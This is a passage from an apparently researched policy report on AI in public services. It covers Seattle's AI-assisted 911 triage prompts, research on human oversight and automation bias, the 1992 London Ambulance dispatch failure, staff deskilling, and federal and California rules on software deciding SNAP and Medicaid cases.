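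Even the lower figure does not show that the prompts worked well. Transfers would rise if the software identified suitable callers whom dispatchers had overlooked, but also if it led dispatchers to transfer people who needed an ambulance. There is also no comparison group to show how much of the rise came from the prompts. The department had introduced the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. Sayre said at a 2025 symposium that dispatchers had not become more consistent.

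Sayre also co-authored both Copenhagen studies, so he knew that accurate software might not improve dispatchers' decisions. But he told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and should next turn it on for more serious calls. When Beekman asked for evidence in 2026, the department, which was paying Corti about $260,000 a year, had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off.

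### What Seattle told the public

Seattle did not tell callers that AI was listening, and its fire department's website did not mention it. A city ordinance requires a review of surveillance technologies likely to raise social justice concerns, but nobody had reviewed the software under that ordinance. In late May 2026, two months after the newspaper started asking, the department confirmed that it used the prompts.

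The city technology officer who wrote the 2019 memo about bias also advised the department at the start to plan how it would share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The advice had little effect. After the memo became public in November 2026, experts called on the department to suspend the software until it completed a public evaluation, FireRescue1 reported.

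In August, the city published an assessment of a different Corti product. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a six-month pilot of Corti Assistant, an app that takes notes while ambulance crews examine patients, but not the 911 prompts. If patients are able to respond, crews tell them about the app, and they can refuse it. A crew member corrects the transcript, then checks the details that a language model has extracted before copying them into the medical record. Unlike these patients, 911 callers were not told about the software used on their calls and could not refuse it, even though it can affect whether an ambulance is sent.

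In September, the city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials about the prompts and the nurse line. Chief Harold Scoggins said the software could display a message based on a caller's words, pace and tone, but the dispatcher decided whether to transfer the call, according to Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this and said people must remain "in the loop". The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, was more concerned about what happened after a call was transferred.

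KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight because the department does not track the calls afterwards. He told the committee that tracking was up to AMR, since these callers were "now out of our system". Kettle replied that an ordinary caller might not see the distinction. Officials also said the University of Washington was evaluating the software but gave no details. Sayre is a professor there, so the evaluation's value will depend partly on who conducts it.

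### Did the AI cause the reported delays?

The wrongful death suit over Seattle's nurse line does not involve the AI prompts. Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with severe knee pain on 8 April 2022, about 20 months before the department switched on the prompts. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line without any advice from software.

Beekman reports in *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait* that Hogan told the nurse she could not walk, eat, drink or reach the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called 911 four more times that evening. When she told one dispatcher she had congestive heart failure, he answered, "We are not going to play that game."

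The ambulance arrived more than ten hours after her first call. She no longer answered her phone, and the crew left after three minutes, apparently without seeing her. Six weeks later someone found her body in the apartment. Her estate argued that lying immobile for so long had worsened her heart disease. The city and AMR replied that nobody had shown that the delay caused her death, and pointed to calls made from her phone about two days later. The estate dropped the city from the case, then settled with AMR on confidential terms in the summer of 2026.

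Such a wait broke no rule because of a contract change. Until 2022, ambulances answering 911 calls had to arrive within an hour. That year, the city exempted those ordered by the nurse line and stopped tracking how long they took. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that Lisa Herbold, who chaired the public safety committee at the time and supported the nurse line, did not know about the exemption. Some other cities have kept response-time standards for such ambulances, or automatically raise the priority of one that is running late.

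OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly lists the lawsuit and delayed responses among the harms to which the software contributed. The dates show that the software could not have contributed to the lawsuit, and no reported case connects a long wait to a prompt from the software.

The prompts could still have made delays more common. If they increased transfers by 32 percent, more callers have been waiting for ambulances that have no response time limit. The city does not collect the response times for these calls, so nobody knows how many callers waited for hours.

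### Adding help and withholding it

Both systems leave the final decision to a dispatcher, but following bad advice has very different consequences in the two cities.

| | Copenhagen alert | Seattle prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher follows a false alarm | An ambulance and a doctor go to someone who is not in cardiac arrest | Someone who needs an ambulance speaks to a nurse first |
| Software misses a case | The dispatcher handles the call as usual | The dispatcher handles the call as usual |
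| Who discovers a false alarm | The crew, on arrival | Perhaps the nurse, or nobody |

The threshold formula gives almost opposite answers for the cardiac arrest alert and the nurse line prompt. For the alert, a 5 percent chance of being right was enough if detecting one arrest was worth 20 wasted trips. A correct nurse line prompt keeps an ambulance available, while a wrong one delays care for a sick person. If that loss is 100 times as large as the gain, *p*, the chance that the prompt is correct, must exceed 100 ÷ 101, or about 99 percent. Seattle has published neither the threshold nor the positive predictive value of its prompts. If 98 percent of the 1,920 additional callers in the earlier example belonged on the nurse line, about 38 people a year did not.

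A nurse can correct some of these errors by ordering an ambulance. Beekman reports that most callers transferred to the nurse line still go to hospital by ambulance. Many of those trips may not be urgent, so they do not prove that the transfer was a mistake. They still reduce the benefit of the nurse line, because it delays the ambulance for these callers instead of replacing it.

Speech recognition errors also matter more in Seattle than in Copenhagen. If the Copenhagen software misheard a caller with a strong accent, it might fail to raise an alert, and the dispatcher would carry on as before. In Seattle, missing the words "chest" or "can't breathe" could make a serious call look minor and trigger a prompt. Emily Bender, a computational linguist in Seattle, argues in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that such systems should be tested across callers' accents, ages and disabilities.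 Seattle has not published such a test.

The dispatcher hears the same call and may notice what the software missed, but it is uncertain how reliably dispatchers do this. In Copenhagen they mostly stuck to their own judgement, which made the alerts less useful but would have protected patients if the advice had been to withhold help. The rise in Seattle's transfers suggests its dispatchers follow the prompts more often. They may find the advice more convincing, want to save scarce ambulances, or be showing automation bias.

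Seattle could find out more at little cost by copying the Copenhagen trial. It could hide half the prompts at random, then compare how often patients in each group needed an urgent ambulance, how long they waited, and whether they were admitted to intensive care or died. The city already has software that links 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes, which it released for other ambulance services to use, according to Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026). But it lacks AMR's record of when the ambulances ordered by nurses arrived. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked whether AMR would agree to change its contract, which has about four years left.

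## When staff can catch errors and take over from failed software

Seattle's fire officials defended their AI prompts by pointing out that a dispatcher makes the final decision. That protects callers only if dispatchers notice when the advice is wrong. Staff need time and evidence to check an output. If the software stops working altogether, they have to do its job themselves, which requires recent practice and enough people on shift.

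### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

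An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Giving the employee real discretion helps less than one might expect, because automation bias can lead officials to accept wrong advice or miss a problem when the software raises no alert. Officials also overrule algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently rejected advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

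The usual remedies for automation bias are also weak. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's recommendations made people trust the recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

Green also objects that a human check lets agencies adopt bad software and then blame the employee who used it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed human check works. The public would then review the evidence, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

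People may not defer to computers more than they defer to each other. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias among 904 participants in one experiment or 1,345 civil servants in another. But the experiments compared two sources of advice, so the result does not show that people catch bad advice from either.

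A stronger reply comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. Green acknowledges this study but considers it an exception.

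An unreliable check can also be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff took part, perhaps partly because of their checks. Green's evidence is a good reason not to treat a human check as proof that software is safe, but less of a reason to remove the check.

### Right and wrong advice for caseworkers

The most relevant experiment tested chatbot advice about CalFresh. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answers, which the researchers had fixed in advance to control how often they were wrong. The number of wrong suggestions ranged from none to 21 per caseworker.

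The table covers the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. It gives the share they answered correctly.

| Suggestion shown | All 35 questions | The 20 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| None | 38.0% | 22.4% |
| Incorrect | 18.5% | 13.2% |

When the chatbot was wrong, caseworkers gave the right answer less than one time in five. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. Caseworkers answered 75 percent of those correctly without advice, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two thirds. Many seem to have dropped an answer they would otherwise have got right.

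They could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following roughly 70 percent of the suggestions, regardless of the chatbot's quality. They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with advice and 38 seconds without it, so they apparently did not take extra time to check the advice.

The advice still helped on average. The control group answered 49 percent of all its questions correctly, while caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 percent of the time, answered 76 percent correctly. Caseworkers whose chatbots were right 80 to 93 percent of the time answered 73 percent correctly. Those chatbots would have done better alone, because the caseworkers rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

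County reviewers would probably catch more errors than the caseworkers in the experiment, who help clients with many programmes but do not decide eligibility. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, while a county worker can check the manual and the case file. However, the questions came from mistakes that real eligibility workers make.

More accurate software will produce fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, staff might catch 50 of the 100 errors that a program makes. If an upgrade cuts the errors to 20 and staff, now more trusting, catch only two, the number of uncaught errors falls from 50 to 18. The upgrade is worth having, even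 though staff now catch 10% of errors instead of 50%.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official writes to them with questions. The model suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the official edited them. The officials worked on past claims, using the model in some weeks and not in others.

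All eight officials liked the tool, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant. Reviewers who did not know which drafts had involved AI saw no overall difference in quality. The tool sped up some simple claims, but on complex ones, editing the draft took up the time the officials had saved. The model was small because it had to run inside the state's secure system, and it is now old. A better one would need less editing. Even so, the trial shows that careful checking can use up the time automation was supposed to save.

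Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should get extra help, and caseworkers can overrule it. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied their decisions using a booking system that assigned jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random. Among people left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Caseworkers had evidently left more people who needed help without it than the algorithm would have. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure, and overruling it also reduced employment overall.

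Poor prediction only partly explains the Swedish result. When caseworkers overruled the algorithm because they expected someone to find work quickly, they did better than chance. Some were probably pursuing aims other than employment, and their decisions would count as mistakes under a measure based on employment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a minority who outperform algorithmic advice, apparently by using information the algorithm lacks.

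None of these studies had county eligibility workers check a proposed refusal of Medi-Cal or CalFresh. Such a test would be easy to run on old cases whose correct outcome is known.

### What makes a check real

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could catch errors because they had evidence other than the algorithm's score. Benefits reviewers need such evidence too. In the case of the office cleaner with dizzy spells, whose hours fell below the CalFresh work requirement, a reviewer who sees only "requirement not met" has nothing to question. The reviewer would have a reason to phone her if the screen showed 46 hours in four weeks, a sharp drop since spring and no recent contact with a doctor.

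Staff need to be able to catch errors in rules engines as much as in AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) warns that caseworkers may rely too much on Avola, a rule-based tool whose recommendations they must approve, because they believe it simply "implements the law". This is a prediction rather than an observed failure, but Tennessee's TEDS produced wrong results when it applied legal rules to missing data.

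Reviewers also need time, and disagreeing should take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. Many offices create this problem by accident. If a worker can accept a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph and find a supervisor to reverse it, a busy worker will accept more refusals. A county could instead require a written reason for every refusal.

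A reviewer might do better still by deciding provisionally before seeing the software's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. This approach takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the whole case.

Staff who spot an error also need the authority to correct it. The nurses in Arkansas who assessed disabled people could see that a formula had assigned too few hours of care, but they could not change the number. In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, published guidance on human oversight. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidance, lists among its conditions that staff can overrule the system without fear of repercussions. Workers do not really have that freedom if their manager counts completed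 cases and queries every reversal.

Finally, someone has to find out what happened afterwards. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not judge their chatbots partly because nobody told them which answers had been wrong. Rambjer could evaluate the Swedish caseworkers because they had to record their reasons and the state knew who later found work. A county could follow a sample of refused applicants to see how many won appeals or reapplied successfully.

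Counties could also test their reviewers directly by adding 50 cases with known errors to each month's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers should know about these tests, because otherwise the added errors would lead them to distrust the software.

### What checking costs

Suppose software proposes 100,000 refusals a month and a worker spends 15 minutes on each:

100,000 × 0.25 hours = 25,000 hours

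25,000 ÷ 140 hours per worker per month ≈ 180 workers

At the $159.13 an hour that the county directors' association uses for a worker's time, this would cost about $4 million a month.

The value of having workers check refusals depends on how many wrong ones they catch. If 5,000 of the 100,000 are wrong and the workers catch 80 percent of those, each corrected refusal takes about six hours of staff time and costs about $1,000. If they catch only 20 percent, close to the rate in the Los Angeles experiment, each correction takes 25 hours and costs about $4,000. Doubling the time per case might therefore lower the cost of each correction, if it more than doubled the number of errors caught.

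A county can spend less by choosing which refusals to check. EDPS (2026) recommends matching the strictness of oversight to the risk. Suppose 20,000 of the refusals involve missing or conflicting data, and these include 3,500 of the 5,000 errors. Checking only those cases would take 36 workers instead of 180, but staff would not catch the other 1,500 wrongful refusals before the people affected appeal.

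Coding errors take much less work to find, because a reviewer needs to spot only one example. If a fault affects 1 percent of refusals, a random sample of 300 files has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and reviewing the sample takes 75 hours. If reviewers recognise the fault only one time in five, they need about 1,500 files and 375 hours for the same chance of finding it, which is still less than three workers' time. Programmers can then search for everyone else affected. The calculation fails if every reviewer misses the fault for the same reason, as could happen with Tennessee's missing markers.

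Even with more staff, checking cannot solve every problem. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, warned that human oversight cannot adequately fix a fundamentally flawed system. If most of the refusals that software proposes are wrong, as in Michigan, the agency should switch it off.

### London in 1992

The best-documented case of staff taking over from dispatch software happened at the London Ambulance Service in October and November 1992. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the service gave up a method that staff could correct by hand.

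In the months before the failure, staff entered calls on the computer but also printed them. Each of London's three divisions had an allocator, who chose the ambulance and worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. If the computer showed an ambulance in the wrong place, they could update its position and overrule the computer's suggestion.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed the paper and merged the three divisions into one. They rearranged the control room, separated allocators from radio operators, and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. They also asked crews and controllers to speak by radio as little as possible. The software still had 81 unresolved faults, including two that the service's staff had classed as severe.

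The software needed nearly perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. It did not get this, because radio signals failed in some areas and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none. The errors then fed on each other:

1. The computer lost track of some ambulances, so it sent the wrong one, or sent two to the same patient.
2. Each mismatch produced a warning message, and the messages accumulated faster than staff could clear them.
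3. The long queue slowed the computer, and older messages scrolled off the screen, where staff forgot them.
4. Patients who were still waiting rang again, so new callers waited longer for an answer.

On 26 October the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes. Somebody cleared the queue of warnings to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. Demand was ordinary, and crews carried fewer patients on both days than the daily average for October. The inquiry concluded that the computer had not broken down on those two days and had largely done what its designers intended. The new arrangement had made it extremely difficult for staff to correct the computer.

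On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to its earlier method. Call takers still used the computer to record calls and find addresses, but they printed the details. Staff then contacted the nearest ambulance station to find a suitable vehicle and sent the job to that vehicle through the computer. The service also put more call takers on each shift, which shortened waits considerably. The arrangement worked reasonably well for a week.

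Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer slowed and then froze. It had run out of memory because three weeks earlier a programmer had left in code that used up a little every time an ambulance went out. The backup computer did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers attached. Staff restarted their machines without success. They listened to the recordings of recent calls to make sure they had missed nobody, then switched to paper, telephone and radio. Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, confirms that the service was fully manual by 6 November.

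The second failure did little harm, partly because it came at a quiet hour. It also helped that staff had been choosing ambulances by hand the day before, recent practice that dispatchers may lack after years of automation. Still, everyone the inquiry team consulted thought the paper system inefficient, and the team recommended a new computer system, introduced in stages.

The number of deaths is disputed. *Safety failure*, a teaching page from Cambridge University's computer laboratory, puts it at about 20 but gives no evidence. The inquiry team stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. This does not rule out such deaths, because a coroner would find it hard to establish that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner.

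### More recent outages

London's dispatch software failed again early on New Year's Day 2017, one of the busiest nights of the year. Staff recorded calls with pen and paper for nearly five hours. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) notes that the service was by then receiving 1.6 million calls a year and had contingency plans for computer failures.

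Outages caused by cyberattacks can last much longer. In January 2024, an attack disabled the computer-aided dispatch system in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, for about nine days. The phones and radios still worked, so call takers wrote down the details and dispatchers sent crews by radio. Someone also had to track every crew's location by hand.

In a centre that relies on a voice agent, an outage would also send the agent's calls to the call takers. If the agent normally completes 80,000 non-emergency calls a year, they would have to answer about 220 more calls a day. A centre that had left jobs vacant because of the agent would have fewer people to answer them than it had before using the agent, and they might also be working on paper.

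Benefits offices can usually wait out a short outage, apart from urgent cases such as CalFresh applications due within three days. In a long outage, the number of staff would matter more than their skill. Software renewed coverage for 432,155 Medi-Cal members whose renewals were due in February 2026. Renewing them by hand at half an hour each would take about 216,000 hours and require more than 1,500 extra workers for that month. The practical fallback is to keep people covered until the software works again. 911 centres have no equivalent fallback because they cannot delay sending an ambulance.

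### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over from an automated system becomes harder as the system improves. She was writing about people who supervise chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then handles only unusual situations, which require more skill than routine work, but gets less practice than before.

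Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When the software fails, a dispatcher who has been accepting the computer's choices may have to work out which crew is about to leave a hospital and which is overdue for a break, which a dispatcher who had been choosing ambulances all evening would already know.

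Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

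Good evidence supports part of this argument, but it comes from other jobs. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the centres adopted it. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Nobody has published a similar comparison for call takers or eligibility workers, so the claim that they will lose skills is still an inference.

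Staff can also gain skill from automation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose software suggested replies. During outages, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it. These agents read and adapted each reply, whereas Bainbridge's operators mostly watched, so whether staff gain or lose skill may depend on how much of the thinking they still do.

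An organisation can also lose knowledge when people leave, as Texas did when it lost experienced eligibility workers. In Indiana, state employees had to correct the new system's mistakes, and many burned out and left, according to a Roosevelt Institute report on AI in public administration. Knowledge can also disappear when it isn't used. When the CalFresh time limit returned in 2026, most California counties had few people who had ever administered it.

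### How new staff learn

California requires new public safety dispatchers to take a basic course of at least 120 hours. They then work beside a trainer, and they commonly need six months to a year or more before they can handle every position alone. Many counties hire eligibility workers into a trainee grade for about a year. These are administrative periods, and no study has measured how long either job takes to learn well. A California unemployment official, whose job is related, still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years, according to Magesh and colleagues.

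Trainees usually start with simple cases. A new call taker on a non-emergency line learns to confirm an address, type while listening and calm an angry caller before taking calls where a mistake could kill someone. A new eligibility worker learns how wages and rent affect a benefit by handling a household with one job before handling one with three jobs and a stepchild. If voice agents take the calls about towed cars and software renews households with steady incomes, new staff will begin with the harder cases. They may learn more slowly, make more serious mistakes or quit sooner. These effects are plausible, but nobody has shown them in either job.

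Software may help novices enough to offset the loss. Two of the Colorado officials said the model often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with the model. Two people are too few to establish a general effect, but Chen, Esposito and colleagues also report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that the Los Angeles chatbot was particularly useful to newer staff. Two of these researchers work for Nava, which built the chatbot. Neither study tested whether novices could later do the work without the software, as they would have to in an outage.

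Novices are also less able to check software because they have less knowledge to compare its output with. But experience alone may not solve this, since years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy in the Los Angeles experiment.

Managers could keep staff in practice by leaving them some of the work that software could do. If a 911 centre trains ten people a year and wants each to take 1,000 routine calls, it needs to keep back 10,000 of the 80,000 calls that software might otherwise complete. At three minutes a call, that is a modest 500 hours of staff time. A county could give trainees some renewals that software has already decided, without showing them the software's decisions, and then compare the two sets of answers. This would give the trainees practice and test the software.

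Bainbridge suggested that experienced staff take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A dispatch centre could have staff choose ambulances themselves for an hour and then compare their choices with the computer's. It could also run regular drills with paper and radios on quiet nights. London's staff did not need such drills in 1992, but a dispatcher hired today may never have sent an ambulance without a computer.

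## Laws and bargaining over the role of staff

A county can choose to leave some decisions to its staff so that they keep up their skills. For CalFresh it must do so, because federal law requires public employees to hold the interviews and make the final decisions. Medicaid law lets software do much more on its own, and federal law does not specify who or what must answer a 911 call. California legislators have tried since 2024 to add state rules, but the three main bills that would have protected the role of public benefits staff all failed.

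### Why SNAP decisions belong to public employees

The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use merit staff to certify households for SNAP. The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), which oversees SNAP within the US Department of Agriculture, says in *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) that certification includes interviewing applicants, deciding eligibility and benefit amounts, and making any change to a case that could affect them. FNS wrote its guidelines on contractors after several had failed. Their staff often knew too little about the programme, and cases were passed between too many people. The description fits Indiana, though FNS named no states.

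Contractors can still do much of the work around the decision. If the state notifies FNS, contractors may scan documents, run data matches and tell callers a case's status. With FNS's approval, they may also explain the rules, reschedule interviews and follow up on missing documents. For example, a contractor can set up a three-way call with an applicant's landlord to confirm her rent, but only merit staff can process what the landlord says. Contractors also can't send notices of missed interviews.

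A state that gives contractors reserved work risks losing federal reimbursement for it. H.R. 1 weakened that threat in October 2026 by halving the federal share of administrative costs. On a $10 million contract, a state would now lose $2.5 million instead of $5 million.

### What software may do in SNAP

The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) issued a memo on bots and AI in January 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The revised memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), lists tools that states already use and sets conditions for new ones.

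| What a state wants to use | What it needs from FNS |
|---|---|
| A bot or virtual agent of a kind already on the list | Notification of a major change |
| AI, or other automation not on the list | Approval in advance |
| Unlisted automation that departs from SNAP regulations | A waiver |
| Unlisted automation that conflicts with the Food and Nutrition Act | A demonstration project, with an evaluation and no net cost |

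Most of the listed tools leave decisions to staff. In Georgia, a bot fills in some recertification cases and flags mismatches, and a merit worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. Illinois lets a bot process a periodic report without a worker if nothing has changed; otherwise, the bot creates a task for a worker.

Texas goes further by using a bot to compare SNAP cases with state and Social Security death records. When someone who lives alone perfectly matches a death record, the bot updates the case to send a notice of adverse action. FNS therefore accepts an automated first step towards ending benefits when the facts seem clear enough. If Social Security had wrongly recorded a living person as dead, that person would have to answer the notice.

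FNS also lets New Mexico's bot register an application in the eligibility system if the applicant already has a record there, but contractors may not register any applications in that system.

A state that wants to use AI must explain how it will limit bias and how the tool will affect access to the programme and the duties of merit staff. It must also explain how it will monitor accuracy and audit individual actions when someone appeals. If an AI tool misread a pay stub, the hearing officer could use the audit to trace the source of the wrong income. But FNS set no minimum accuracy, and its memos are guidance without the force of law. A voice agent that held the whole interview would conflict with the Act, so it would presumably need a demonstration project.

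The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) has since become more open to replacing merit staff with other people. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised that states could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. SNAP has such a law, and FNS is still reviewing how the advice and that law interact. Meanwhile, in a May 2026 memo, *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, FNS invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify households, though the memo does not cover software. Such a project could go further than Indiana's contract with IBM, under which state employees still made the final decisions.

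The merit staff rule gives applicants less protection than it appears to. Missouri's interview line failed even though public employees ran it.

### When software may decide Medicaid cases alone

The federal regulation 42 CFR 431.10 allows a state Medicaid agency to delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies with merit staff. In California, these are the counties and Covered California. But the regulations do not require an employee to look at each case, and agencies must try automatic renewal first, so software may approve people without human review.

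Under 42 CFR 435.952, a Medicaid agency cannot deny or end coverage because of information from a database unless it has first asked the person about that information. It must also consider every other category in which the person might qualify, which Tennessee's TEDS failed to do reliably.

Suppose a wage record shows that a single adult earns $2,400 a month, above the Medi-Cal limit of about $1,800. The software cannot end her coverage on that basis alone. The county has to ask her about the income, and she can stay covered if she proves that the job has ended. If she never sees the letter, she can lose coverage for not replying, even if no employee has considered whether the wage record was right. The regulation protects against false inferences like those drawn from tax records in Robodebt, but it does much less to prevent procedural denials.

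H.R. 1 contains similar protections for the new Medicaid work requirement. States must use available data where possible before asking for documents. If someone still appears not to comply, the state must send a notice and continue coverage for 30 days so the person can show that they comply or are exempt. The law also bars health plans, and contractors with financial ties to them, from deciding whether members have complied. Kern Family Health Care's voice agent could therefore remind a member to report her hours, but the plan could not judge whether she had worked enough.

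### The right to notice and a hearing

People who lose benefits also have constitutional rights, whether a person or a computer made the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged a procedure that let officials stop their welfare payments before a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to three, reasoning that an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing.

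The Court required the government to give recipients notice with reasons and let them speak and question witnesses before stopping their payments. An impartial official then had to decide the case based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision. Justice Hugo Black objected that agencies would respond to the cost by investigating applicants for longer before approving them.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before the government ends a person's Social Security disability benefits. It set out a test that weighs what the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. A programming fault matters under this test because it can raise the risk of error for thousands of people at once.

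Medicaid regulations apply the *Goldberg* standards and generally require ten days' notice. Suppose a county sends a notice on 15 March that coverage will end on 31 March. A member who requests a hearing before coverage ends can stay covered until the decision. A member who waits until May can still appeal, since federal rules allow up to 90 days, but may have no coverage in the meantime.

SNAP has a similar rule, but benefits continue during an appeal only until the household's certification period ends. A household that misses its recertification interview therefore has no benefits to continue. Homonoff and Somerville studied these households in San Francisco.

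Hearing rights are also of little use to people who can't tell what went wrong, as the Florida and Tennessee cases showed. The same problem arose in Idaho, which had used a formula to cut the care budgets of disabled adults. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order protecting them because the state's notices had not properly explained the cuts. The next year, a trial judge held that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

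### Federal AI policy and 911

The main federal policy on government AI is M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on matters such as safety or access to benefits. Its examples include decisions on federal benefits and safety-critical functions in emergency services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train staff to oversee it, and offer people a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements.

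The memo binds federal agencies, so it applies to the Social Security Administration but not to a county welfare department or a local 911 centre. Even at Social Security, a voice agent that only answers general questions might not count as high-impact.

Federal communications rules for 911 mostly govern phone companies, which must route calls and provide locations. Professional standards cover how quickly centres answer. NENA recommends answering 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95 percent within 20, while California's standard is 95 percent within 15 seconds. If a centre's voice agent picked up after two seconds, the centre could appear to meet these targets even if callers waited three minutes for a person, unless it measured the time to reach a call taker.

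California has one law that might limit the use of AI on 911 calls. SB 438, enacted in 2019, bars public agencies, with some exceptions, from handing 911 call processing to anyone but another public agency. Legislators were concerned about private dispatch companies, not software. A city that bought a voice agent could argue that it was still processing the calls itself, with a new tool. The law does not cover non-emergency lines, where California's centres use these agents.

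State agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services and benefits must disclose it, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2412* (2026). The duty does not cover counties or local 911 centres. The European Union's AI Act classes software that evaluates or prioritises emergency calls as high-risk and requires human oversight under rules that are being phased in.

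### SB 1220 and SB 1248

California's first attempt to protect benefits staff from AI was SB 1220, a bill by Senator Monique Limón. It would have barred state and local agencies from contracting with benefits call centres that used AI to eliminate or automate workers' core tasks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

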